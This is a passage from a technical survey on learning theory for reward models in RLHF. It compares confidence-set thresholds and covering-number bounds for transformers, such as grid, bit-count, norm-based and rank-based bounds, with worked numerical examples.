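N is a covering number for the excess losses at resolution 1/n, where n is the total number of rounds. A function's excess loss is its log-loss (the negative log-likelihood of a label) minus that of r*, and the distance between two excess losses is their largest gap on any pair and label. A cover of the rewards at resolution 1/(2n) gives a cover of the excess losses at resolution 1/n, so N is no larger than N(1/(2n)), the number that the elementary proof uses. The two thresholds therefore use essentially the same covering number, but the elementary one multiplies its logarithm by 1 and GINOP's multiplies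 it by 660 at S = 5.

In the one-parameter example, S = 1 and the multiplier is 180. After 1,000 pairs, GINOP's threshold at δ = 5% is about 2,300 nats. Two values of θ can differ by at most 2,000 nats on that many pairs, so the threshold excludes nothing. If annotators split evenly on pairs that differ by 1 in φ, GINOP's threshold excludes θ = 1 after about 25,000 pairs. The elementary threshold excludes it after about 75, or 120 with the extra log n that makes it valid at every round.

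GINOP's larger radius controls a stricter measure of error. For every member of the set, the expected excess log-loss, summed over all past pairs, is at most 4ζ_t. This sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which, unlike the Hellinger distance, has no upper limit. S appears in the radius because the log-loss can vary more when rewards have a wider range. GINOP's set also remains valid at every round and for pairs chosen using earlier labels, but this can't explain the multiplier, because the extra log n provides the same protection.

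For small errors, the expected excess loss is roughly proportional to the squared error in the reward difference times the sigmoid's slope at the true difference. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use this to avoid assuming the smallest slope everywhere. As the learner improves, it increasingly compares good responses with each other, where the true difference is near zero and the slope is near its maximum of 1/4. Their bound on regret, the total reward lost over n rounds, is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

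√(4·n·D·log(N/δ)) + κ·D²·log(N/δ).

D is a version of the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for each pair, some function in the class is close to the truth on all earlier pairs but clearly wrong on that one. D has a role similar to the one C has with fixed data.

Removing κ from the leading term improves on earlier bounds, but the improvement may matter only when n is very large. Ignoring the omitted factors, the κ term is larger than the leading term until n exceeds κ²D³·log(N/δ)/4, which at S = 5 is about 120 million × D³·log(N/δ). The improvement also may not require such a large radius, since for small errors the squared Hellinger distance depends on the local slope in the same way.

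### Other ways of counting

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) builds its set by least squares. The set contains every preference function whose squared differences from the best fit sum to at most 8·log(2n·N(1/n)/δ) over past pairs. In the one-parameter example, this set excludes θ = 1 after about 2,800 evenly split pairs, which is between the numbers needed with the elementary threshold and with GINOP's.

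Their guarantee has no explicit κ because they measure regret in preference probabilities instead of rewards, but it can still depend on κ through the eluder dimension. When preferences are an increasing function of a linear score, their bound on that dimension includes the squared ratio of that function's largest slope to its smallest, which is (κ/4)² for the sigmoid.

Wu and Sun use randomisation instead of optimism. Their learner draws a reward function at random from its current posterior and acts as though it were true, so it never searches a confidence set. The set appears only in the proof, but the entropy remains in the bound. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also randomise, with linear rewards, and replace the covering number with an explicit expression in the number of parameters.

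In Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, the learner simply trusts the best-fitting reward. This works because their objective penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under any candidate reward gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. No candidate can therefore send the policy far outside the data. For a class of M candidates, a shortfall of at most g in the penalised objective requires

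n ≥ 6η·e^(2η+1)·C₀·log(M/δ)/g,

where C₀ measures how well the data cover pairs of reference responses. The required n grows as 1/g instead of 1/g², which is a large saving when g is small. But the factor in front of C₀ is about 120 at η = 1 and 1.8 million at η = 5.

The table shows what each analysis counts. For the online methods, n is the number of rounds, and the last column lists the main factors that multiply the entropy inside the square root of the regret bound.

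| Analysis | Method | What it counts | Resolution and metric | Factors multiplying the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Likelihood set, fixed data | Brackets of preference probabilities | 1/n, summed over both outcomes, worst pair | C²κ² |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | Likelihood set, online | Cover of excess log-losses | 1/n, worst pair and label | Eluder dimension and the radius multiplier; κ in a separate term |
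| Chen and colleagues | Least-squares set, online | Cover of preference probabilities | 1/n, worst pair | Eluder dimension |
| Wu and Sun | Random draws, online | Brackets of reward differences | 2/n, worst pair | κ² and the squared eluder dimension |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Random draws, online, linear rewards | No cover; P·log(n/P) instead | None | κP² |
| Wu and colleagues | Best fit only, fixed data | M candidates | None | η·e^(2η) and C₀, with no square root |

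Wu and Sun name linear, generalised linear and kernel classes as examples with a small eluder dimension. Transformers are not among them.

### How many pairs does each nat require?

The guarantees for fixed data give the number of pairs needed to keep the shortfall to at most g. For each nat of the threshold ζ, FREEHAND's route through probabilities needs 6C²κ²/g² pairs, and the direct route needs 24C²κ/g². The next table sets C = 1 and allows a shortfall of one tenth of R.

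| Largest reward difference R | κ | Pairs per nat, through probabilities | Pairs per nat, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 16,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 22 | 33,000 | 5,900 |
| 5 | 150 | 540,000 | 14,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.9 billion | 530,000 |

For the 26 million curated pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2, the closeness bound could exclude the constant reward at thresholds up to 2.5 million nats. With the same pairs and R = 5, a guarantee about the policy requires a much smaller threshold, at most 1,800 nats by the direct route or 48 nats by the route through probabilities.

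These figures assume C = 1. If C is 130, as the 200-token example allows, 26 million pairs support a threshold of only about a tenth of a nat. At δ = 5%, even the smallest possible class, with a single bracket, has a threshold of 4 nats, so the guarantee fails for every class when coverage is that poor.

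## How does the covering number grow with the number of parameters?

In the toy class used so far, each parameter affects the reward of only one kind of response, so the metric entropy is easy to calculate. In a transformer, every weight can affect the reward of every response, and a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones. The metric entropy therefore depends on how much the reward can change when the weights change.

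### A grid on the weights

Suppose each of the P trainable parameters lies between −B and B. Let the sensitivity s be the maximum change in the reward, on any input, per unit of the largest change in any parameter. If no parameter changes by more than 0.001, the reward changes by at most 0.001s.

Now place grid points 2ε/s apart along each weight's range. Every weight lies within ε/s of a grid point, so rounding all the weights to the grid changes the reward by at most ε. The functions with grid weights are therefore an ε-cover. Each range has length 2B and holds about Bs/ε points. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, allow three extra points for the ends and obtain

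log N(ε) ≤ P·log(3 + Bs/ε).

For the one-parameter reward θ·φ, B and s are both 1. At ε = 0.01, the formula gives 103 functions, close to the 100 found earlier.

P multiplies the logarithm, which contains the weight range B, the sensitivity s and the resolution ε. With the other quantities fixed, doubling B adds at most 0.69 nats per parameter, the same as halving ε. Doubling P usually more than doubles the entropy, because s adds up the effects of moving all the weights at once and so tends to grow with P. In a linear reward with P features between −1 and 1, the sensitivity is at most 1 for each weight alone but P for all of them together. For 8 billion features, this adds log P, or 22.8 nats, per parameter. The resolution 1/(2n) adds another 17.8 nats when n is 26 million, which brings the linear class to about 41 nats per parameter.

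The proof uses the grid, but a learner does not have to search it. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, study an estimator that does search a grid, to fit curved surfaces to data. For curves in three dimensions with quadratic fits, each candidate has 23 parameters. With 1,000 data points and a spacing of 1/1,000, the grid has roughly 10⁶⁹ candidates, but the logarithm of that number is only about 159 nats. Computation grows with the number of candidates, but statistical error grows with its logarithm.

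### How an attention layer amplifies a change

The sensitivity of a transformer depends largely on its attention layers, where each token collects information from the others. Let x₁, …, x_T be the vectors for the T tokens, each with d entries between −a and a. In the form that Kong and colleagues use, one attention head gives token j the output

Σᵢ pᵢ·Vxᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(xᵢᵀUxⱼ).

U and V are d × d matrices of trainable weights between −B and B. The attention weights pᵢ are positive and sum to 1.

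Suppose an earlier layer changes every entry of every vector by at most η. This affects the output in two ways:

- **Through the values Vxᵢ.** Each entry of Vxᵢ is a sum of d products, so it changes by at most Bdη.
- **Through the attention weights pᵢ.** The score xᵢᵀUxⱼ is a sum of d² products, each containing two input entries, so it changes by at most 2aBd²η. The total change in the attention weights is at most twice that, or 4aBd²η. These weights multiply vectors with entries as large as aBd, so the output changes by at most 4a²B²d³η.

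When a and B are at least 1, the two effects add up to at most 5a²B²d³η. A full layer adds the outputs of J heads to its own input, and Kong and colleagues bound the layer's amplification by 6Ja²B²d³. Neither bound depends on the number of tokens, because attention takes an average over tokens, and averaging over more of them doesn't make the result more sensitive.

A linear layer amplifies a change in its input by at most Bd, whatever the input's size. Attention has an extra factor of a² because the input appears three times in its formula, twice in the score and once in the value, so larger activations (the numbers passed between layers) make an attention layer more sensitive.

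In a stack of layers, these amplifications multiply. Let k_ℓ be the most that layer ℓ's output can move per unit change in its own weights, and let q_ℓ be its amplification of changes in its input. A change in layer 1 moves that layer's output by up to k₁, and layers 2 to L then amplify the movement in turn. Adding the contributions of all the layers gives

s ≤ k_L + q_L·k_(L−1) + q_L·q_(L−1)·k_(L−2) + … + q_L⋯q₂·k₁.

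If no k_ℓ exceeds k and no q_ℓ exceeds q, with q at least 2, the sum is at most 2k·q^(L−1). The metric entropy is then at most about

P·[(L − 1)·log q + log(2kB/ε)].

The sensitivity grows exponentially with depth, but taking the logarithm makes depth a linear factor. Each new layer adds its own parameters and another log q nats for every parameter already in the network.

### An explicit bound for softmax transformers

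Kong and colleagues carry out this calculation in full. Let F be the width of the feedforward blocks, which follow the attention layers and process each token separately. Let m be the number of hidden layers in each block, usually one, and v the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For B ≥ 1 and F ≥ d, their theorem is

log N(ε) ≤ (2vd + 4JLd² + 3LmF²)·log(3 + (6J)^(10L²)·(B(F + 1))^(38L²m)·B/ε).

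The factor in front of the logarithm is an upper bound on the number of parameters. The theorem covers networks that score every possible next token. A reward head replaces the final v × d matrix with a single row, which lowers this factor but does not change the logarithm.

Take L = 32, J = 32, F = 14,336, m = 1 and B = 1. These dimensions are typical of transformers with about 8 billion parameters, the size of the largest Skywork-Reward-V2 models. The logarithm then has three sizeable parts:

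- 10 × 1,024 × log 192, or about 54,000 nats, from the heads;
- 38 × 1,024 × log 14,337, or about 372,000 nats, from the feedforward width;
- 18 nats from the resolution, for 26 million pairs.

The total is about 426,000 nats per parameter, some ten thousand times the figure for the linear class.

The exponent is proportional to L², rather than the L that a constant amplification q would give, because activations can grow from block to block. In the proof, one block with these dimensions can enlarge its input by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the bound on a single activation after 32 blocks is about 10⁴⁵⁷. Since attention's amplification contains a², its logarithm increases steadily with the block's position, and the sum of these logarithms over all blocks grows as L².

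Part of the total comes from simplifying the formula, since the proof uses the last block's activation bound for every block and then rounds the exponents up. Using each block's own activation bound in the same lemmas gives about 34,000 nats per parameter. If no activation ever exceeded 10, the lemmas would give about 1,900 nats per parameter, and this figure would grow linearly in L.

That last case is closer to real transformers, which use layer normalisation to rescale their activations at every layer. The class in the theorem has no such step. Adding it would stop the activations from growing, but normalisation divides by the size of its input, so it strongly amplifies changes to a very small input. A rigorous bound would need to account for this amplification.

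The factor in front is also large. With d = 4,096, each head's full U and V matrices bring the class to about 38 billion parameters, and the theorem uses an upper bound of 88 billion. The full bound is about 4 × 10¹⁶ nats. Real models use fewer parameters by factoring U into two thin matrices, the key and query matrices.

Kong and colleagues compare their class with the class of all functions on T tokens, whose entropy grows as v^T. With a vocabulary of v = 32,000, there are 3.3 × 10¹³ possible three-token inputs. A lookup table that can assign any reward from 0 to 5 to each input has an entropy of about 6 × 10¹⁴ nats at the same resolution. The bound for the transformer is about 60 times higher than that. At four tokens, the lookup table's entropy exceeds the transformer bound, and each further token multiplies the table's entropy by 32,000.

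Kong and colleagues use the theorem to find how fast a next-token predictor's error falls as the training data grow. They let the depth L increase no faster than a power of the logarithm of the amount of data, so a factor of L² hardly affects the rate. But for a fixed network with 32 layers, that factor multiplies the bound by about a thousand.

The weight range also matters more in deeper networks. In the 32-layer example, doubling B from 1 to 2 adds about 27,000 nats per parameter, because B is part of the base raised to the large power. Weights can be much larger in shallow networks. *Learning Theory of Transformers* (Shi and Liao, 2026) obtains a nearly optimal rate for learning smooth functions with two-block softmax transformers, even though the cap on the weights grows as a power of the inverse of the required accuracy. At a fixed depth, this growth adds only a multiple of the logarithm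 of that inverse to the entropy per parameter.

### A bound with linear growth in depth

Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, state a bound whose logarithm is linear in L. Their transformers receive T worked examples in the prompt and predict the answer to a new one. They use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step and multiplies the raw scores by the values. If Y is the cap on the size of the output, the bound is

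log N(ε) ≤ 24Ld(d + F)·log[((B + 1)(Y + 2)²(T + 1)dF)^L/ε].

T appears here because linear attention sums over the examples instead of averaging them. With the same dimensions as before, 1,000 examples, and an output cap of 5, the logarithm is about 960 nats. The factor in front of it is about 11 times the number of parameters in the class, so the bound is about 10,000 nats per parameter, roughly a fortieth of the softmax figure.

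However, the proof has a gap because it applies the cap on the network's original input to every layer, although activations can grow in this class too. Linear attention multiplies three copies of its input by three weight matrices, so one layer can turn inputs of size 1 into outputs of order B³. The next layer cubes these and multiplies them by another B³, giving outputs of order B¹², whose sensitivity to a weight is of order B¹¹. For two layers, the lemma behind the bound allows a sensitivity of order only B⁶ as B grows.

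Large weights matter in this application because Ching and colleagues let B grow as T². Their argument would give linear growth for networks whose activations stay below a fixed cap at every layer, but it doesn't establish this for the class they define.

### Counting stored models

There is a much simpler way to count. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. With b bits per weight, there are at most 2^(bP) settings of the weights, and so at most 2^(bP) reward functions. The logarithm of this number is

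bP·log 2 ≈ 0.693bP nats,

which is 11.1P at 16 bits and 2.8P at 4 bits. For 8 billion parameters, it comes to 89 billion and 22 billion nats. Some 4-bit formats also store scale factors that groups of weights share, and these add slightly to the count.

This class is finite, so a threshold of 0.693bP + log(1/δ) is enough for containment, without brackets or a resolution ε. The count also holds without bounds on the weights or activations, so it applies to models with layer normalisation and any kind of attention.

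The grid bound of 426,000 nats per parameter is about 615,000 bits per weight. It is this large because the grid must be fine enough that rounding the weights changes no reward by more than 1/(2n), even in the most sensitive network in the class. Storing weights in 16 bits does not guarantee this.

The bit count instead relies on a stronger form of realizability, that some setting of the b-bit weights reproduces the reward differences of r* exactly. Using fewer bits lowers the entropy but makes this assumption less plausible, since the weights can represent fewer functions.

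The assumption only needs to hold approximately. If the closest stored function is within ε of r* on every prompt and response, adding 2εn to the threshold keeps that function in the confidence set, because the log-likelihood changes by at most 2ε per pair, as shown earlier. For 26 million pairs, an error of 0.01 adds 520,000 nats, which is small compared with 89 billion. The set then contains a close approximation to r*, though perhaps not r* itself. The count doesn't show whether such an approximation exists at 4 bits or at 16.

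The grid gives the lower count only when Bs/ε is below about 65,000, the number of values that 16 bits can represent. The one-parameter reward with 1,000 pairs meets this condition, since the grid gives 7.6 nats and 16 bits give 11.1. With 26 million pairs, the product of the weight range and the sensitivity would have to be below about 0.0013, which is impossible for a useful transformer.

The table compares the counts for the 32-layer example.

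| Method | Nats per parameter | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem of Kong and colleagues | 426,000 | Weights between −1 and 1 |
| Same lemmas, separate activation bound for each block | 34,000 | Weights between −1 and 1 |
| Same lemmas, no activation above 10 | 1,900 | A mechanism that limits activations |
| 16-bit weights | 11.1 | True reward in the 16-bit class |
| 4-bit weights | 2.8 | True reward in the 4-bit class |

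With 26 million pairs, even at the lowest figure, the threshold is thousands of times too high for the closeness bound to rule out the constant reward.

### Different weights, same function

These counts treat every setting of the weights as a separate function, although many settings compute the same one. Swapping two hidden units in a feedforward block, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the block's output unchanged. A block with F hidden units therefore has F! equivalent orderings, and a network with L such blocks has (F!)^L.

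Counting each group of equivalent settings once lowers the entropy by about L·log F!. For F = 14,336, log F! is about 123,000, so the reduction across 32 blocks is 3.9 million nats. Treating reorderings of the attention heads as equivalent removes another 2,600. The total reduction is about 0.004% of the 89 billion nats.

Ignoring the order of the hidden units saves little because each unit has many weights. With d = 4,096, a unit has 8,192 incoming and outgoing weights, which account for about 91,000 nats at 16 bits per weight. Ignoring the order saves fewer than 9 nats per unit.

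Rescaling produces more duplicates. If a unit uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the output. Fixing the unit's scale reduces the number of free parameters by at most the equivalent of one of its 8,192 weights.

Attention has a larger symmetry. With 32 heads and d = 4,096, each head's key and query matrices are usually 128 × 4,096. Multiplying one by any invertible 128 × 128 matrix, and the other by a matching inverse, leaves their product U unchanged. This makes 128² of the head's roughly one million key and query parameters redundant, or 1.6%. The saving is smaller in stored models because rounding breaks most of these equivalences. Even a 1.6% saving on every weight in the network would only lower the 16-bit count from 11.1 to 10.9 nats per parameter.

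## How does it grow with the size of the weights?

The counts so far grow with the number of weights times the logarithm of their size. For a single matrix, this gives an entropy of the form (number of entries) × log(norm), where the norm is a single number for the overall size of a vector or matrix. *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Trauger and Tewari, 2023) compares this with norm-based bounds, which have the form (norm) × log(number of entries). The paper argues that norm-based bounds suit networks with more parameters than data, provided the norms are reasonable, but this condition is hard to meet for a transformer.

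### Maurey's sampling argument

Suppose a linear reward w·φ has P weights whose absolute values sum to at most B, and the feature vector φ has length at most 1. Bernard Maurey's sampling argument shows that an average of a few very simple vectors comes close to w, however large P is.

We choose position j with probability |wⱼ|/B and form the vector that has B in that position, with the sign of wⱼ, and zeros elsewhere. If the absolute values of the weights sum to less than B, we assign the leftover probability to the zero vector. This random vector has mean w and length at most B, so the average of k independent draws has a mean squared distance from w of at most B²/k. At least one possible average has a squared distance no larger than that mean, so it lies within B/√k of w. Since φ has length at most 1, the rewards computed from that average and from w differ by at most B/√k on every input.

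Now set k = B²/ε², rounded up. Each pick has 2P + 1 possible results, so there are at most (2P + 1)^k averages, and they form an ε-cover:

log N(ε) ≤ (B²/ε²)·log(2P + 1).

With 8 billion weights, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this takes 100 picks and comes to 2,350 nats. Covering the same weights by counting parameters takes about 24 billion nats. The advantage disappears at fine resolutions because 1/ε² grows much faster than log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. In this example, counting parameters gives the smaller figure once ε falls below about 0.000016.

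Capping the sum of absolute values is a strong restriction. If every one of the P weights has the same size and w has length 1, the sum is √P, or about 89,000 for 8 billion weights. Theorists would rather cap the length of w, and a theorem that Tong Zhang proved in 2002 allows this. For weights of length at most B and any N inputs of length at most 1, it gives

log N(ε) ≤ 36·(B²/ε²)·log(2⌈4B/ε + 2⌉N + 1).

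This bound does not depend on the number of parameters. For the 52 million responses in 26 million pairs, with B = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 80,000 nats. However, Zhang's cover is accurate only on the N chosen inputs, unlike Maurey's, which is accurate on every input.

### Through attention and depth

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, extend Zhang's theorem to transformers. They begin with a single matrix and cover it one column at a time. The squared errors of the d columns add up, so each column may contribute at most ε²/d. If no column is longer than C_∞, the log covering number is about d·C_∞²/ε² nats for each column and d²·C_∞²/ε² for the whole matrix.

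Attention averages over tokens, so only the largest error on any token matters. The cover therefore has to be accurate on each of the T token vectors in each of the n inputs, which is nT vectors in total. Zhang's bound depends on the number of vectors only through its logarithm, so the context length T enters as log(nT).

Edelman and colleagues tested this prediction by training transformers to compute the AND of three hidden bits among T random bits. The number of examples needed grew more slowly than T. At T = 400, a model trained on 100 examples overfitted, while one trained on 200 learned the right function.

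For a network of L layers, their theorem is, up to constants and other logarithms,

log N(ε) ≲ (C₂L_σ)^(O(L)) · d²·B_w²·C_∞²/ε² · log(nT).

Here C₂ caps the spectral norm of every matrix, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. L_σ is the steepest slope of the activation function, and B_w caps the length of the output head's weight vector.

The exponential factor comes from errors in early layers, which the later layers amplify. Edelman and colleagues remark that it can be avoided when the spectral norms and the slope are at most 1. Their own lemma doesn't support this. It bounds the amplification of one layer by

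q = L_σ·‖W_C‖·‖W_V‖·(1 + 4‖W_QK‖),

where the three norms are the spectral norms of the output, value and combined query-key matrices. With every norm equal to 1, q is 5. In a 32-layer network, an error in the first layer can then grow by a factor of 5³¹. The entropy contains the square of this factor, which is about 2 × 10⁴³.

Smaller weights would bring q down to 1. If the query-key norm stays at 1, the product of the other two norms must then be at most 1/5. Each layer of this architecture would shrink its signal at least fivefold, so after 32 layers the reward would have absolute value at most about 4 × 10⁻²³ times B_w, and almost every reward in the class would be practically constant.

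### Which norm?

Trauger and Tewari remove the context length from the bound. They flatten each matrix into one long vector and apply Maurey's argument to it, which gives

log N(ε) ≤ (B²/ε²)·log(2d² + 1)

for a d × d matrix whose absolute entries sum to at most B. This cover is accurate on every input of length at most 1, so neither n nor T appears. In their experiment, one-layer transformers learned the majority vote of nine hidden positions from 300 examples. As the sequences grew from 20 to 200 tokens, neither the sum of the absolute weights nor the gap between training and test loss showed any trend.

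Their multi-layer bound still has a factor exponential in L, and the sum of the absolute values of a wide matrix's entries can be very large. The example in the table is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that preserves the length of every vector and whose entries are all ±1/64.

| Norm | Value | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 1 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm (root of the sum of squared entries) | 64 | 4,096 |
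| Sum of column lengths | 4,096 | 17 million |
| Sum of absolute entries | 262,000 | 69 billion |

The matrix has 17 million entries. A later version of Edelman and colleagues' theorem uses the sum of column lengths, whose square here equals the number of entries. The square of the norm in Trauger and Tewari's bound is 4,096 times larger. In both bounds, the squared norm is divided by ε² and multiplied by a logarithm, so for a matrix like this they exceed the parameter count at every useful resolution. They can be much lower for matrices with only a few large entries or columns.

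Truong (2024), in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, takes whichever count is smaller. One of the two is norm-based. The other uses the rank ρ, the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. A rank-ρ matrix is the product of two thin orthogonal matrices and a list of ρ scale factors. Covering these three parts separately gives, for a d × d matrix with spectral norm at most B and inputs of length at most 1,

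log N(ε) ≤ ρ(2d − ρ)·log(cB/ε),

where c is an unspecified constant. With d = 4,096 and ρ = 64, the factor in front is 520,000, about 3% of the number of entries. At full rank it is d², and the formula becomes an ordinary parameter count. Truong's generalisation bounds cover only single-layer transformers, although the count for a single matrix also applies inside deeper networks.

Truong acknowledges that trained matrices usually have full rank, and proposes using an effective rank instead. This ignores the directions that the matrix barely stretches, which introduces an error no larger than the largest stretch ignored. The method works for one layer at a moderate resolution, but in a deep network, later layers may amplify the error. If the resolution is 1/(2n) with n = 26 million pairs, and each of the 31 later layers amplifies the error by a factor of 5, the first layer could ignore only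 directions stretched by a factor of less than about 4 × 10⁻³⁰, so few trained matrices would lose any rank.

### Between rank and norm

Any matrix stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions, and the amounts σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are its singular values. The largest is the spectral norm, the number of non-zero ones is the rank, and the sum of their squares is the squared Frobenius norm. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, use a family of measures that connects the last two:

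S_p = σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …, for p between 0 and 2.

At p = 0, S_p is the rank, with the convention that zero singular values contribute 0. At p = 2, it is the squared Frobenius norm. The p-th root of S_p is called a Schatten norm, although it isn't strictly a norm for p below 1.

Their proof splits each matrix at a cut-off τ. At most S_p/τ^p singular values can exceed τ, so the strong directions form a low-rank matrix that costs about d·S_p/τ^p nats to cover. The remaining singular values are all at most τ, so the rest of the matrix has a squared Frobenius norm of at most dτ². Zhang's theorem covers it for about d²τ²/ε² nats, with a factor of d because the output is a vector. Raising τ makes the first part cheaper and the second more expensive. The two balance when τ^(p+2) = S_p·ε²/d, which gives

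log N(ε) ≲ S_p^(2/(p+2)) · d^((2p+2)/(p+2)) · ε^(−2p/(p+2)).

At p = 0 this is ρ·d, with no power of ε. At p = 2 it is the Frobenius norm times d^1.5/ε.

An intermediate p can give a lower value than p = 0 or p = 2. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has singular values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 17 million at p = 0, 1.3 million at p = 1 and 3.4 million at p = 2. But at the finer resolution ε = 1/(2n), with n = 26 million pairs, p = 0 gives by far the lowest of the three.

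For a whole network, Sakai and Imaizumi bound the gap between training and test loss by a complexity factor divided by √n. The square of that factor corresponds to the entropy, so the next table lists the squares of the entries in their comparison. All matrices are d × d with bounded spectral norms, q is the largest amplification of any layer, and G is an upper bound on the Frobenius norm.

| Bound | Frobenius norm at most G | Rank at most ρ | Spectral norms only |
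|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and Imaizumi | G·q^L·L²·d^1.5 | ρLd | Ld² |
| Edelman and colleagues | G²·q^(2L)·L³·d | q^(2L)·L³·ρd | q^(2L)·L³·d² |
| Trauger and Tewari | G²·q^(2L)·L³·d² | q^(2L)·L³·ρd² | q^(2L)·L³·d³ |

The entries for the two older bounds are worst cases, which Sakai and Imaizumi obtained by converting one norm into another. For a particular trained network, either bound could be lower than its entry in the table.

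In the last column, the new bound is Ld². The architecture has three d × d matrices per layer, or 3Ld² weights, so with only spectral norms capped, the best of these bounds is again proportional to the parameter count. In a rank count, the factor q^L moves inside a logarithm, which the table omits. For layer ℓ that logarithm contains (L − ℓ)·log q, which averages 25 nats over 32 layers at q = 5. With the logarithm included, the entropy in the rank and spectral columns therefore grows as L², as it did for a grid with constant amplification.

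Sakai and Imaizumi's theorem holds for all values of p at once, so a user can choose p separately for each matrix after training. This adds a term of order L·log(L + log d), about 118 for 32 layers and d = 4,096, which is negligible compared with the other terms. The choice helps with a generalisation bound, which concerns the trained network. A confidence set, however, must contain the true reward r*, and the singular values of the trained network don't limit those of the weights that represent r*. Realizability then becomes a stronger assumption, because some network within the chosen caps must reproduce the true reward differences.

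### The BERT Miniatures test

Sakai and Imaizumi examined how the bounds behave on real weights using the BERT Miniatures, a set of small public versions of the language model BERT. They adapted the leading complexity factors to BERT's architecture, computed them from the released weights, and compared how fast they grow as models get deeper, starting from 2 layers, or wider, starting from d = 128. Their own factor grew more slowly than that of Edelman and colleagues with both depth and width.

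The method could use any p between 0 and 2 for each matrix, but it selected p = 0 for every matrix, layer and attention head in every model. This is partly because each head's query-key and value-output products have rank at most 64 by construction. The feedforward matrices have no such limit, and their singular values decay slowly. For them, the depth and width factors that come with a larger p outweighed any gain from it. So the slower growth mostly reflects the advantage of counting ranks over measuring norms, which is equivalent to counting parameters when a feedforward matrix has full rank.

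Sakai and Imaizumi say that the absolute bounds are "likely to be numerically vacuous" for these models. The comparison omits constants and some logarithms, and the public releases don't include the training losses needed for a comparison with actual generalisation gaps. The models are also far smaller than current reward models.

### Sampled inputs and all inputs

The covers of Edelman and colleagues, and those of Sakai and Imaizumi for p above 0, are accurate only on the inputs in a given sample, but the standard theorem for confidence sets requires brackets that hold on every possible input.

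Part of that theorem still holds with a sampled cover. For a fixed dataset, the containment proof takes the prompts and responses as given and averages only over the labels, so the cover may depend on the responses and the set still contains r* with the stated probability. The closeness bound also holds on average over the training pairs, but it no longer follows for new pairs, because two functions that agree on every training response may disagree elsewhere. Generalisation theorems handle new data by comparing the sample with a second, hypothetical sample, and a longer proof could do something similar here. If the learner chooses new pairs based on earlier labels, the inputs depend on the labels, and a cover fixed in advance has to work for any inputs that might come up.

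For a linear reward with 8 billion weights and a weight vector of length at most 1, at ε = 0.1, Zhang's theorem gives 80,000 nats on 52 million sampled responses. But on all feature vectors of length at most 1, the log covering number is at least P·log(1/ε), or 18 billion nats, because two rewards are within ε of each other only if their weight vectors are.

Language models, however, take sequences of tokens rather than arbitrary vectors. With a vocabulary of v tokens and fixed embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), there are only v^T possible inputs of length T. Zhang's theorem holds for any finite number of inputs, so we can apply it to all of them at once. With v = 32,000 and T = 1,000, it gives 37 million nats for the linear example.

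The same substitution works for deep transformers, replacing log(nT) with log(T·v^T) = T·log v + log T. For 52 million responses of 1,000 tokens, the logarithm is about 25 over the sampled responses and about 10,400 over all possible inputs. The entropy therefore rises by a factor of about 420, and a bound that was logarithmic in the context length becomes roughly linear in it. The first layer's query-key and value matrices avoid this increase because they act on single tokens, and there are only vT combinations of token and position. Every later matrix receives vectors that can depend on the whole sequence.

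Covering the weights directly avoids the problem, since two matrices that are close in spectral norm give similar outputs on all bounded inputs. Trauger and Tewari's covers have this property, as do Truong's rank counts and the p = 0 case of Sakai and Imaizumi. For their architecture with all spectral norms at most 1, the constants are easy to fill in:

- A full-rank matrix costs d²·log(1 + 2/δ) nats at spacing δ, by another of Truong's theorems.
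- Moving all three matrices in a layer by δ changes that layer's output by at most 4δ.
- Each later layer amplifies this change by at most 5.

Suppose each of 32 layers gets an equal share of the allowed error, and the output head's weight vector has length at most 5. At a resolution of 1/(2n) for 26 million pairs, the entropy is about 50 nats per parameter. Half of this comes from amplification and 18 nats from the resolution. With d = 4,096, the class has 1.6 billion weights and a total entropy of about 80 billion nats. The entropy per parameter is far below the 426,000 nats of the general softmax theorem, because the architecture here keeps activations from growing, but it is still more than four times the 11.1 nats of 16-bit storage.

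In this class, the two kinds of bound also respond differently to larger weights. Doubling all the layers' spectral norms from 1 to 2 raises q from 5 to 36. This adds about 32 nats per parameter to the direct count, and it multiplies the factor from the first layer's errors in the norm-based bounds by about 10⁵³.

### What the architectures leave out

Sakai and Imaizumi list three standard components that their analysis omits: residual connections, multiple attention heads and the usual forms of normalisation.

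A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which raises the layer's amplification from q to at most 1 + q. Raising the amplification from 5 to 6 adds about 3 nats per parameter to the direct count. But residual connections can also help, because they carry the signal forward when a layer's own contribution is small. If each of the L layers amplifies errors by 1 + 1/L, the total amplification stays below e, and the reward doesn't shrink to zero.

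When a layer adds the outputs of J heads with the same norm limits, Edelman and colleagues' entropy bound for the layer is J³ times the bound for one head, or about 33,000 times for 32 heads. A bound from counting parameters grows only in proportion to the number of weights, up to a logarithmic factor.

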